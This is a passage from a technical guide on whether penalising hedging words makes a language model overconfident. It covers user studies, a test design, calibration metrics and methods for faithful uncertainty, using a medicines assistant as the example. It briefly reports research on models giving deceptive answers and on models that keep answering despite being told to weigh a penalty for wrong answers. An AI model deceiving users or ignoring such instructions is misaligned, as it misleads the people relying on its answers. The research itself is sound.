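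The moves were the same for everyone, but each group of about 42 people saw them presented differently. One group read the original messages, and another read messages with an added description of the chosen piece. Two more groups read the messages with descriptions and with hedges on some moves. For one, the researchers hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, a hedge appeared whenever the model's reported uncertainty passed a threshold. A fifth group read the original messages and could also see the board.

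| Messages | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With description | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| With description, hedges on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| With description, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original, board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Hedging half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones cut people's acceptance of wrong moves from 57% to 36% and had little effect on their acceptance of right moves. By the formula above, those hedges have an AUROC of about 0.75. No real model can place hedges this way, because it would have to know which of its moves were wrong.

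The model's own uncertainty separated wrong moves from right ones with an AUROC of only about 0.55, close to the 0.57 for unprompted hedges. People who saw hedges based on this uncertainty questioned many more right moves and only a few more wrong ones. They would have decided better with the descriptions alone, which supports the developer who wants to cut habitual hedging. The descriptions helped even without hedges, because people could compare them with what they had asked for. An assistant that repeats the name and strength of the medicine before giving a dose lets the user make the same kind of check.

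Dropping uninformative hedges helps more when the model is more often right. The model in the study was right on only 36% of the moves. For every 100 moves, the model-based hedges led people to question about 7 more right moves and 4 more wrong ones than descriptions alone did. If the model had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, they would have questioned about 17 more right moves and fewer than one more wrong one.

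For medicines, it may still be worth questioning 17 right answers to catch one wrong one, because a needless call to a pharmacist takes only a few minutes, while a wrong dose can put someone in hospital. A developer has to decide how many unnecessary checks one avoided error is worth, and that number will be very different for a quiz app.

### Hedges in ordinary conversations

The effect looks much smaller outside experiments. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 368,644 real exchanges in which a user replied to something the assistant had claimed or recommended. A language model classified each reply as accepting the answer, checking it ("Are you sure?") or challenging it. In 71% of cases, the user continued without checking or challenging the answer.

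The ratio of users checking an answer to accepting it was 10% higher after answers with uncertain wording (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%), and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher (1% to 7%). In requests for technical help, checking was 8% higher and challenging was 14% lower, so users there seem to have treated a hedge as a reason to ask more questions rather than to object.

These comparisons control for the topic, the length of the answer and the model, but they can't show that the hedges caused the checking, because difficult questions could lead to both hedging and checking. The records also leave out anyone who looked the answer up elsewhere, so they could understate the effect.

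The contrast with the experiments is still large. One likely reason is that participants in the trivia studies had little to go on except the opening phrase, while a real user has the whole answer and some knowledge of the subject. Another is that hedges are so common. In Biswas and Lin's data, 62% of the answers from Grok, xAI's assistant, contained uncertain wording. When most answers carry a warning, users can't tell from it which few need checking. The small rise in checking suggests that even routine hedges have some effect, but penalising most of them would probably change users' behaviour very little.

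### Measuring the information in your own hedges

The developer of the medicines assistant can make the same count before applying any penalty. One person grades a sample of unpenalised answers as right or wrong, and another marks the hedges without seeing the grades. The developer can then calculate the AUROC from h_w and h_r.

The sample needs enough wrong answers. With 800 right and 200 wrong answers and hedging rates like those Sadi and colleagues found, the AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.03. With 80 right and 20 wrong, the margin is about 0.10, too wide to tell 0.57 from 0.50.

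Counting each phrase separately is more useful than counting all hedges together. For example, "It depends" might appear equally often in right and wrong answers, while "I'm not certain" might appear mostly in wrong ones. An overall AUROC of 0.57 would not show that difference. Rare phrases will need a larger sample.

Testing the assistant's own readers is also worthwhile, since they may already have learned to skip its hedges. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) used a method that is easy to copy. The researchers generated a neutral answer to each claim, then made one version with hedges such as "I'm not sure" and another with assertive phrases such as "Undoubtedly". For the medicines assistant, readers could see one version of each answer and say whether they would follow it or ask a pharmacist. Half of the answers should be wrong, to show whether hedges make readers more careful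 with wrong answers in particular or with all answers. Readers should see corrections to the wrong answers at the end.

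## Testing whether suppressing hedges makes a model overconfident

Counting hedges beforehand shows what a penalty could remove, but not what the assistant will say under the penalty. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that penalised hedging words in a model's final answers and then measured calibration, so a developer who needs to know will have to run the test. The developer should first decide what would count as overconfidence, then ask the assistant the same questions with and without the penalty.

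### Three ways a penalty could cause overconfidence

- Surer wording: the assistant gives the same answer as before, but without "I think".
- Changed answers: the assistant gives a different answer, or answers a question it would otherwise have declined.
- Changed estimate: when someone asks how likely its answer is to be right, the model gives a higher figure than it would have given without the penalty.

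More confident wording can do harm even when the facts stay the same. In the puzzle-game study by Poelitz and colleagues, hedging on wrong moves made people less likely to accept those moves and lowered the AI's apparent confidence by 50 points on a 100-point scale. A penalty that removed such hedges would presumably reverse both effects.

A judge can check whether a response changed in content or only in wording. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) had models analyse statistical data under various kinds of pressure from the prompts. When the data had a hidden confounder, harsh negative pressure changed only the tone in 25 of 30 responses, and it changed the factual claims in none. The models hedged more in that case, but the same comparison works when they hedge less.

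Preventing the assistant from opening with "I think" could change its answer, because a model chooses each token based on the ones before it. This could even make answers more accurate. In an early experiment with GPT-3, *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) found significantly lower accuracy when an expression of uncertainty came before the answer (63% against 80%).

The penalised words may also be the ones that begin an abstention. *Dr. No* (2026) tested the opposite change, a bias in favour of abstaining. The researchers gave models questions about images, some of them unanswerable, and added between 0.5 and 10 to the logit of the option to abstain. At high values, the models identified nearly all the unanswerable questions but lost accuracy on the others. A bias of around 1 to 4 gave the best balance. The bias changes the outcome when the abstention option trails the leading answer by less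 than the amount added. Similarly, a penalty of λ on the first token of an abstention can turn it into an answer when that token leads by less than λ.

An accuracy score can miss an increase in overconfidence. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested models' knowledge of people, places and other entities, and Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of them correctly. But Llama described 30.0% falsely and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often. A penalty that shifted a model from Llama's results to Gemma's would nearly double its false answers without changing its accuracy.

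A model that stops abstaining will sometimes answer correctly. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), researchers repeated questions on which models had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. At that rate, every 100 lost abstentions would produce 66 right answers and 34 wrong ones, which might be acceptable in a quiz app but not in a medicines assistant.

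Unlike trained suppression, a decoding penalty can change the model's confidence estimate only by changing the text the model reads when it rates an answer. The wording of that text does seem to affect the estimate. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) reports that inserting "possibly" into factual statements brought the confidence of several Gemma 3 models closer to their accuracy, while "certainly" had less predictable effects. Yoon and colleagues also found that removing the hedges from reasoning chains raised the model's stated confidence.

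### The nearest published experiment

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, suppressed hedges inside a model instead of at its output. They gave Qwen3-4B short logic puzzles. In one, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, but not the white one. The question is whether it is in the blue box, and the right answer is that it might be. The evidence left the answer open like this in 300 puzzles and settled it in another 150.

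Mazzaccara and colleagues looked for features (patterns of activity in the model) that were more active when the model expressed uncertainty and that also pushed it towards words such as "might" and "could". They then suppressed the 20 strongest features while the model answered puzzles it had got right before. The share of answers that correctly expressed uncertainty fell from 99% to 0%. Suppressing random features had no such effect. When they instead suppressed the 20 features most closely tied to certainty, the answers that expressed certainty stayed 100% correct, so they concluded that this model makes flat assertions by default.

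The same features affected abstention. In another version of the task, the model could reply "I don't know", and it gave a definite answer to 82 of the 300 unsettled puzzles. Boosting the features threefold changed 30 of those answers to "I don't know". In a third version, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It chose the top rating on 241 of the unsettled puzzles, and the same boost lowered only one of those ratings. Hedging, abstention and stated confidence can therefore respond very differently to the same change, so a test has to measure all three.

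This experiment shows that suppressing hedges at their source can make a model write an unjustified "is" where "might" was correct. It doesn't show that a token penalty would do the same, because a model that can't write "might" could write "may". The experiment also tested one small model with its reasoning switched off, on puzzles whose answers follow from the text, whereas a medicines assistant mostly has to recall facts.

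### Choosing the questions

The test needs questions on which the assistant normally hedges. For *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a high-school student added "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me" to 100 questions for three small models and had GPT-4o-mini score the hedging from 0 to 4. On questions of opinion, the average fell from 1.59 to 0.43. On factual questions such as who wrote *Hamlet*, it could only fall from 0.07 to 0, because the models had hardly hedged to begin with.

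For the medicines assistant, a reasonable test set would be 1,000 factual questions with reference answers, drawn from real conversations and difficult enough that the assistant gets perhaps 30% wrong. Another 250 questions should have no answer, such as what the correct dose is of a medicine that doesn't exist, to show whether the penalty makes the assistant invent answers.

The questions should be open-ended, since customers don't supply answer options. Yoon and colleagues found that options raised some models' AUROC by giving them a clue to whether they were correct. If a model's answer was not among the options, the model picked the closest one and lowered its confidence from 95% to 85%.

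### The six arms

The developer then puts every question to the assistant under five treatments, or arms, and makes a sixth by editing.

| Arm | Treatment | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | The assistant as it is, run twice | The starting point, and how much answers vary by chance |
| Hedge penalty | λ = 1, 2 and 4 on the listed hedges | The full effect of the penalty |
| Placebo list | The same strengths on unrelated tokens | The effect of disturbing the text at all |
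| Instruction | A prompt that tells the model not to hedge | Whether asking has the same effect |
| Backtracking | Whole hedging phrases blocked | Whether the effect depends on blocking single tokens |
| Edited answers | Unpenalised answers with the hedges taken out | The effect of wording alone |

This takes ten runs of 1,250 questions, or 12,500 answers, counting the second unpenalised run. The second run is needed because an assistant that samples its words gives some different answers even when nothing has changed.

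Testing three penalty strengths is better than testing one because the effect may not grow steadily. *Tone Matters* (2026) reports an uneven effect from prompts that pressed vision-language models increasingly hard for an answer. The models' false answers became more assertive from the first level of pressure to the second, but neither their frequency nor their assertiveness kept rising after that.

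The placebo list serves the same purpose as the control words in the accuracy tests, and the developer has to match it to the hedge list in the same way.

The edited answers make the same claims as the unpenalised ones in surer wording, so any difference between those two arms comes from the wording. If the penalised arm differs from the edited arm by more than chance would explain, the penalty has changed the assistant's claims.

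A second model can do the editing. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a prompt to have a model rewrite text to match a given set of hedges, changing only the tone and preserving the meaning. A developer could adapt this prompt to ask for no hedges. The editing model shouldn't add "definitely" or "clearly", because the edits should imitate the effect of a penalty, which usually leaves a plain statement. Most edits will be small, because models tend to use only one uncertainty marker per sentence, according to *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026).

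Length needs checking afterwards, as *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) did after swapping words to give the same explanations a hedged, neutral or confident tone.

The editor should remove hedges that express doubt about the answer, such as "I think" and "I'm not sure", and leave words that describe the facts. In the pencil puzzle, "might" is the answer, and deleting it would turn a true statement into an unsupported one. The same applies to "may" in "This tablet may cause drowsiness". If the penalty list includes "may", the penalised arm could still lose such words, and the comparison will rightly count that as a change in what the assistant says.

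### Grading the answers

Graders mark each answer as right, wrong or not attempted, and separately as hedged or not, without knowing which arm it came from. They need a rule for telling hedged answers from abstentions. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, describes partial abstentions such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". A customer could follow a dose named in such a reply, so it makes sense to grade the dose and mark the answer as hedged.

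Graders can agree with each other and still not follow the grading rules. Sadi and colleagues had two people grade the same set of factual answers, including 19 that only asked for clarification. The rules counted these as abstentions, but both graders marked all 19 as wrong. In all, the researchers had to correct 247 grades. Marking abstentions as wrong could hide the harm of a hedge penalty, because the score wouldn't change when an abstention turned into a false answer.

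### The measures

The developer should report accuracy on the answerable questions. The abstention rate should be reported separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, because a fall in abstention is bad on unanswerable questions but may be good on answerable ones. It is best to report both the number of confident errors and the error rate among unhedged answers. Users would learn the rate from experience, but it can stay the same while the number of confident errors grows.

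The Brier score needs a confidence for each answer:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

Here c_i is the confidence in answer i, y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and N is the number of answers. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. An answer given with 50% confidence scores 0.25 either way.

The Brier score reflects both how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the first, and AUROC measures the second. A worse Brier score alone doesn't show which of the two has changed, so the developer should report all three metrics.

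There is no obvious way to count abstentions in these scores. Tao and colleagues left them out of ECE and counted them as zero confidence in AUROC. If a penalty changes the abstention rate, leaving abstentions out means that each arm is scored on a different set of questions. The developer can avoid this by calculating the scores on questions the assistant attempted in every arm and reporting the rest as abstentions gained or lost.

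Confidence scores can't replace the abstention rate either. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), researchers told models that wrong answers carried a penalty and instructed them to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer. The instruction made almost no difference, and the models kept answering.

### Turning words into numbers

Hedges don't state a percentage, so their confidence has to be estimated. One solution is Tao and colleagues' small scoring model, which estimates how confident a text sounds to readers and is therefore suitable for measuring whether wording has become surer. Its scores were typically about 7 points off people's average rating on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 with a direct prompt. (These figures are the square roots of the published mean squared errors.)

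A simpler method assigns one number to hedged answers and another to the rest, but the choice of numbers matters a great deal. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) grouped two models' answers from memory by the words they used:

| Wording | Right, Qwen model | Right, Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
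| No such word | 58.7% | 61.1% |

Answers without a hedge were right about 60% of the time, well below the accuracy of answers in which the models said they were confident. Even before any words were penalised, a reader who assumed that an unhedged answer was 90% likely to be right would have trusted both models too much. The researchers reported no expected calibration error (ECE) for the hedges because the words have no fixed numerical value. A developer who wants a score should assign each hedge a probability before seeing the results, then repeat the calculation with at least one other set of probabilities.

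### The model's own estimate

To find out whether the model's estimate has changed, the developer has to ask the model for it in a separate call with the penalty switched off. The call should start a new conversation containing only the question, the answer and a request for the probability that the answer is right.

The request has to ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. A vague question such as "How confident are you?" could measure either that or how firmly the model says it could defend the answer. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) call these belief and commitment. They asked models for both and found that the two could diverge sharply when models gave deceptive answers. They also put finished answers to the same model in a fresh conversation, without the instructions that had produced them, and the test here needs the same procedure.

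Each answer is worth rating twice. The model first rates only the bare claim, such as "two tablets every six hours", so that the wording can't affect the rating. If claims from the penalised arm get lower ratings than those from the unpenalised arm, the penalty is producing answers that the model rates as doubtful. The model then rates the full answer. If the edited version gets a higher rating than the original, removing the hedges has raised the rating, since both versions make the same claim.

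Written confidence ratings tend to bunch together, which leaves little room to detect a change. Yoon and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rated more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers at either 85% or 95%. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same problem and instead uses forced decoding, in which the software supplies the reply and records the probability the model assigns to it. Asad and colleagues similarly measured the probability the model assigned to "True" when judging an answer. Both methods need access to token probabilities.

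Repeated sampling can measure a model's confidence without relying on the model to rate itself. The developer asks each question 20 times with the penalty off, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and takes the share in the largest group as the confidence. On SimpleQA, a related method separated gpt-oss-120b's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.47 for confidence judged from the model's wording. For GPT-5 mini, however, the wording was slightly more accurate (0.76 against 0.73).

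The 20 samples should come from the unpenalised assistant because a penalty can make answers agree by removing the alternatives, much as banning "think" made "I know" more common. To measure hidden doubt directly, the developer can then take the questions on which the samples disagreed and count how often each arm answered them without a hedge.

### A worked case

Suppose the assistant answers all 1,000 answerable questions. Without a penalty, it gets 300 wrong and hedges 200 answers, of which 110 are wrong. With the penalty, it still gets 300 wrong but hedges only 20 answers, of which 15 are wrong. The scores treat a hedged answer as 50% confidence and an unhedged one as 90%.

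| | No penalty | Hedge penalty | Edited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Hedged answers | 200 | 20 | 0 |
| Confident errors | 190 | 285 | 300 |
| Error rate among unhedged answers | 23.8% | 29.1% | 30.0% |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.243 | 0.250 |
| ECE | 0.120 | 0.192 | 0.200 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The Brier score without the penalty comes from three groups of answers:

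(200 × 0.25 + 610 × 0.01 + 190 × 0.81) / 1,000 = 0.210

With the penalty, the groups contain 20, 695 and 285 answers:

(20 × 0.25 + 695 × 0.01 + 285 × 0.81) / 1,000 = 0.243

In this case, the penalty has changed only the wording. The penalised assistant is more overconfident on every measure, with no change in accuracy, but the edited answers score about the same, and they contain exactly the claims the assistant made without a penalty. The small gap between the two columns arises because the editor removed every hedge, while the penalty left hedges in 20 answers.

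Before accepting that conclusion, the developer should compare the answers question by question, because equal totals could hide changes in both directions.

The size of the result depends on the probabilities assigned to hedged and unhedged wording. The assistant was already overconfident before the penalty, because its unhedged answers were counted as 90% confident but were right only 76% of the time. An assistant that said "70% sure" before every answer would have had the same Brier score of 0.210. If the developer instead uses the accuracy measured without the penalty, which is 45% for hedged answers and 76.25% for the rest, the Brier score still worsens, from 0.194 to 0.209, but by less than half as much.

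### When the answers change too

Now suppose the penalty also turns 40 right answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into right ones, all of them unhedged. The assistant then gets 330 answers wrong, and 315 of these are confident errors. If hedged answers still count as 50% confident and unhedged ones as 90%, the Brier score rises to 0.267.

The edited arm doesn't change because its answers come from the unpenalised assistant. With the same 20 hedges left in, it has 285 confident errors and a Brier score of 0.243. So of the 125 additional confident errors, 95 come from more confident wording and 30 from changed answers. The developer could address the 95 by restoring the hedges, for instance by adding a warning to doubtful answers after the model has written them, but this wouldn't correct the other 30 answers.

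The placebo arm then shows how many of the 30 are specific to hedging. If that arm has 325 wrong answers, only about 5 are, and a weaker penalty or backtracking may avoid most of the rest.

The unanswerable questions can reveal a change that editing can't reproduce. Suppose the unpenalised assistant declines to answer 150 of the 250 and the penalised one declines 100. The 50 additional answers are all false because no true answer exists. None of these errors would appear in the edited arm, because removing "I'm not sure" from an abstention doesn't produce a dose.

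### How many questions are enough

Because every arm uses the same questions, the precision depends on how many answers change between right and wrong. When the difference in accuracy is small, its 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(d / n)

where n is the number of questions and d is the share of them on which the two arms differ in correctness. If 10% of the answers change, 1,000 questions fix the difference in accuracy to about ±2 points. With 1,000 different questions in each arm and accuracy around 70%, the margin would be about ±4 points, and it would take some 4,200 questions per arm to do as well as the paired test.

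Sadi and colleagues' comparison of complete and incomplete questions is an example. The models answered both versions in 469 cases. In 97 of those cases, only the answer to the complete version was right, and in 20, only the answer to the incomplete version was. The other 352 cases had the same result in both versions, so they give no evidence about the direction of the change. The split of 97 to 20 is far too uneven to be chance.

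In the invented case, 50 answers changed correctness, 40 for the worse and 10 for the better. The test would clearly detect this loss of 3 points, because the margin is about 1.4 points. A loss of 1 point would be harder to detect. If 10% of answers change, reducing the margin to 1 point takes nearly 4,000 questions. Comparing the two unpenalised runs gives the value of d to expect from chance alone.

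Results for subgroups are less certain. On the 250 unanswerable questions, a 20-point fall in abstentions has a margin of error of about 5 points. But the penalised assistant hedged only 20 answers, so its 75% error rate on those answers has a margin of about 19 points. That is too wide to tell whether the remaining hedges are more informative.

### Errors that spoil the test

The worst mistake is to leave the penalty on while asking for the model's confidence. If the scale includes "unlikely" or "not sure" and those words are penalised, the model will tend to choose a higher step because the penalty blocks the lower ones, and the result will look like a changed estimate. This mistake is easy to make when an application adds the same logit bias to every request. A numerical scale offers some protection, but switching the bias off is still necessary.

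A judge that looks only for listed words will exaggerate the harm. If the penalised assistant hedges 100 more answers in unlisted words, and 55 of those are wrong, the true number of confident errors in the first worked case is 230, not 285. The judge also has to read to the end, because a hedge can move from before the answer to after it. When the student's prompt demanded no qualifiers, Claude Haiku 4.5 said flatly that eating meat is unethical, then added that this straight answer had been misleading. Even with a detailed rubric, the judge in that study gave exactly the same score as a human rater on only 67 of 100 responses.

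Changes in length can also affect accuracy. *Phare* (2025) tested 17 models with system prompts that asked for concise answers, and 11 of the models did significantly worse on factual questions, by up to 20%. An instruction not to hedge may have the same effect if it also makes the model's answers shorter. The developer can check for this by comparing answer lengths across the arms. If answers in the instruction arm are much shorter, a further run that asks only for brevity would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from length.

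Finally, the developer shouldn't use the test questions to choose the strength of the penalty, as Lotfi and colleagues did with their hesitation words. The λ with the fewest confident errors on those questions may have done best by chance. A separate set of perhaps 300 questions is enough to choose a strength. The developer should write down that choice, the list of hedges and the numbers assigned to the wording before running the 1,250 test questions.

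## Reducing needless hedging without hiding doubt

If the test shows that a penalty adds confident errors, the developer still has to deal with customers who find the medicines assistant too hesitant. The assistant should hedge less only when its confidence is high. A token penalty can't do this because it subtracts the same λ at every level of confidence.

Researchers have tried to make a model's wording reflect how uncertain it is by fine-tuning it, steering its internal activity, prompting it and editing its finished answers. Most of these models hedged too little to begin with, so the results are good evidence that a model can learn to hedge when it is uncertain, but much weaker evidence that the same methods remove needless hedges.

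A method works for the medicines assistant if it lowers the share of hedged answers on questions where repeated samples agree, without lowering it on questions where they disagree.

### Training a model to hedge in proportion to its doubt

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, call a hedge faithful when it matches how consistently the model gives the same answer. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, builds its training examples from the model's own answers:

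1. Sample ten answers to each question.
2. For each answer, find the share of the other nine that contradict it. The confidence is 1 minus that share.
3. Look up the phrase that people associate with that level of confidence.
4. Work the phrase into the answer, or add it at the end.
5. Fine-tune the model on the questions and the hedged answers.

Suppose one of the ten answers gives a dose of two tablets, and three of the other nine contradict it. The confidence is 1 − 3/9, or 0.67, which falls in the band for "likely" (0.55 to 0.70). The training example then reads "It is likely that the dose is two tablets". The method needs no reference answers because it trains the model to express uncertainty without trying to correct its facts.

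To score the result, the researchers compare confidence with decisiveness, which is how sure the wording sounds on a scale from 0 to 1:

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

They average this within ten bands of confidence and then across the bands, so a model can't score well just by being sure of most things. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. The table gives results for OLMo2 13B, a downloadable model, on three sets of factual questions. PopQA is the hardest and includes questions such as who directed a little-known film.

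| Version | Faithfulness: PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Accuracy: PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Told to express uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 24.9% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
| Fine-tuned, phrase worked in | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| Fine-tuned, phrase at the end | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 23.1% | 41.1% | 64.9% |

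The gain in faithfulness is large, and it carries over to two question sets that Eikema and colleagues didn't train on. Accuracy was 0.4 to 3.6 points lower than with the plain prompt. When they sampled 20 answers per question before and after training, the mix of different answers stayed very similar.

But the accuracy score counts an answer as right if the reference answer appears anywhere in the text, so "It is almost impossible that Woody Allen directed it" would count as right if he did direct it. On PopQA, 54% of the answers from the version with the phrase worked in used "impossible" or "almost impossible". A medicines assistant can't tell a customer that it is almost impossible that the dose is two tablets. In the lowest bands it should decline to answer, and above 0.9 it could drop the phrase "it is certain" and state the dose plainly. Nobody has tested those two changes, but the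 method does tolerate different wording. A second set of phrases, from "highly improbable" to "definite", scored 0.80.

The training can also add the needless hedging that the developer wants to remove. On 94 of 932 PopQA questions, the fine-tuned model was less faithful than the original, and the largest drops in faithfulness came where the model was confident but its new wording sounded less confident.

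A faithful model can still be wrong. If it gives the same wrong dose ten times, it will learn to state that dose firmly. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B in a similar way and compared how confident its wording was with whether its answers were correct. On NQ-Open, calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.44 to 0.28 and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On the harder SimpleQA, ECE barely moved (0.78 to 0.76) and AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.58. The SimpleQA result is worrying because confidence in wrong answers matters most on hard questions.

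Fine-tuning requires a model with downloadable weights or a provider that offers training. Eikema and colleagues needed about 15 hours to generate their data and 2.5 hours to train each model on one data-centre GPU. Using GPT-5 to judge the results cost about $25 per 1,000 questions. Once trained, a model costs about the same per answer as before. Nearly all their answers made a single claim, so a long answer about a drug's dose, timing and side effects would need more work to give each claim its own confidence.

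*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) pursues the same goal with reinforcement learning.

### Steering the expression of doubt

As a model reads a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, averaged these lists over questions that a model answered with heavy hedging, did the same for questions it answered firmly, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction r for each layer. Software can then add some amount α of it to the activations h while the model writes:

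h ← h + α × r

In all three small models that Ji and colleagues tried, a positive α made the wording more doubtful and a negative α made it firmer. Steering acts on the model's tendency to express doubt rather than on a word list, so switching from "perhaps" to "possibly" would do less to evade it. But setting a small negative α and leaving it there has the same flaw as using a fixed λ, and Ji and colleagues didn't test what a negative α does to confident errors.

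Their calibration method chooses α separately for each question. It samples ten answers, measures how much their meanings vary, and compares that with the doubt expressed in the wording. If the answers vary more than the wording suggests, α is the size of the gap, up to a limit. Otherwise α is zero, even if the wording is too doubtful, so the method can add hedges but never remove them. The table gives averages over three sets of factual questions, with confident errors as a share of all answers.

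| Model | Confident errors | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

Confident errors fell a lot, while correct answers fell only a little. For Llama 3.1 8B, about two thirds of that drop in confident errors came from giving fewer wrong answers, mainly because the model refused more often, and the rest came from hedging the wrong answers that remained. Customers who already find the assistant too hesitant won't welcome the extra refusals.

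As a control, Ji and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B in random directions by the same amounts, and this alone produced part of the benefit. On NQ-Open, confident errors fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random directions and to 26.2% with the real one. On TriviaQA, they fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with random directions and to 19.0% with the real one, so random steering achieved about three quarters of the reduction.

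Two of their examples show how the method can go wrong. In one, the model was asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East, and it correctly named the Harlem River. With α at 0.14 it still named the river but added that it was uncertain, and with α at 1.4 it said it couldn't verify the answer. In the other example, the published samples all named the right winner of the 2013 Grand National but disagreed about details such as the jockey and the winning time. The software counted these differences as doubt about the winner, and the steered model declined to answer. Anyone who uses sampling to measure a medicines assistant's confidence in a dose should compare only the doses, since the advice around them will vary.

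Other experiments also suggest caution about steering strength. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) steered models away from overconfidence and found that ECE and the Brier score usually improved up to a moderate strength, then levelled off or got worse. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to what the developer needs because it steered stated confidence down on some questions and up on others. This cut ECE to between a quarter and a seventh of its original value. The study measured the confidence a model states when asked, so it is only indirect evidence about hedges in ordinary answers.

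Steering requires access to the model's activations, which most commercial interfaces don't provide. It needs no fine-tuning, but measuring the model's doubt by sampling takes ten extra answers per question. Ji and colleagues could avoid the sampling by using a small model to predict the doubt from the activations, though this led to somewhat more confident errors.

Steering may also make the writing worse. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which covers traits such as personality, steered text scored 49 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted text. Steering also often made Gemma switch languages in the Taboo study. Those experiments didn't steer hedging, so the damage could be smaller here, but steering is still the last of the four methods to try.

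### Prompting for faithful uncertainty

Prompting takes the least effort and works with any model that accepts a prompt. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, first measured how faithful 16 models were with a plain prompt, using nearly the same score as Eikema and colleagues. The models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. Scores were low mostly because the models sounded certain whether or not they were. A simple instruction to express uncertainty helped somewhat, and its exact wording mattered little. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives 0.5 to 0.7 as the typical range for leading models.

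Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write longer system prompts. The most effective kind describes the assistant as good at judging when it is likely to be right, and gives examples of language for different degrees of doubt. The table shows faithfulness on PopQA, using the better of the two prompt writers in each case.

| Model | Simple instruction | Prompt with hedge examples only | Full prompt |
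|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Prompts that contained only the examples of hedging language produced at least half of the gain, so a developer could start with those. Accuracy stayed about the same. Human raters preferred the full prompt's answers to the simple instruction's in 83% of comparisons, which suggests that readers don't object to hedges in themselves.

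These scores compare a model's wording with its own consistency, and a method that improves calibration can make them worse. Liu and colleagues tried Fact-and-Reflection prompting, which is designed to improve calibration by having a model list relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence. With this method, GPT-4o mini's faithfulness on PopQA dropped from 0.57 to 0.21.

There is fairly good evidence that prompting models to hedge improves their calibration. Tao and colleagues' instruction to hedge when unsure lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on SimpleQA for every model they tested. ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 0.471 to 0.467 for GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting.

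The developer of the medicines assistant also needs a prompt that works in the other direction. It might tell the model to give the dose plainly when it is sure, to say so when it isn't, and never to add a hedge out of politeness. No published result shows that a model which hedges everywhere will start giving doses plainly and still admit when it is unsure. The prompt is easy to try as an extra arm in the six-arm test.

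### Editing hedges after measuring confidence

The developer can also edit the answers without changing the model. When an answer contains a hedge, the software runs the same question through the model ten more times and compares the doses. If at least nine of the ten match the original, a second model removes the hedge. Otherwise the answer stays as it is.

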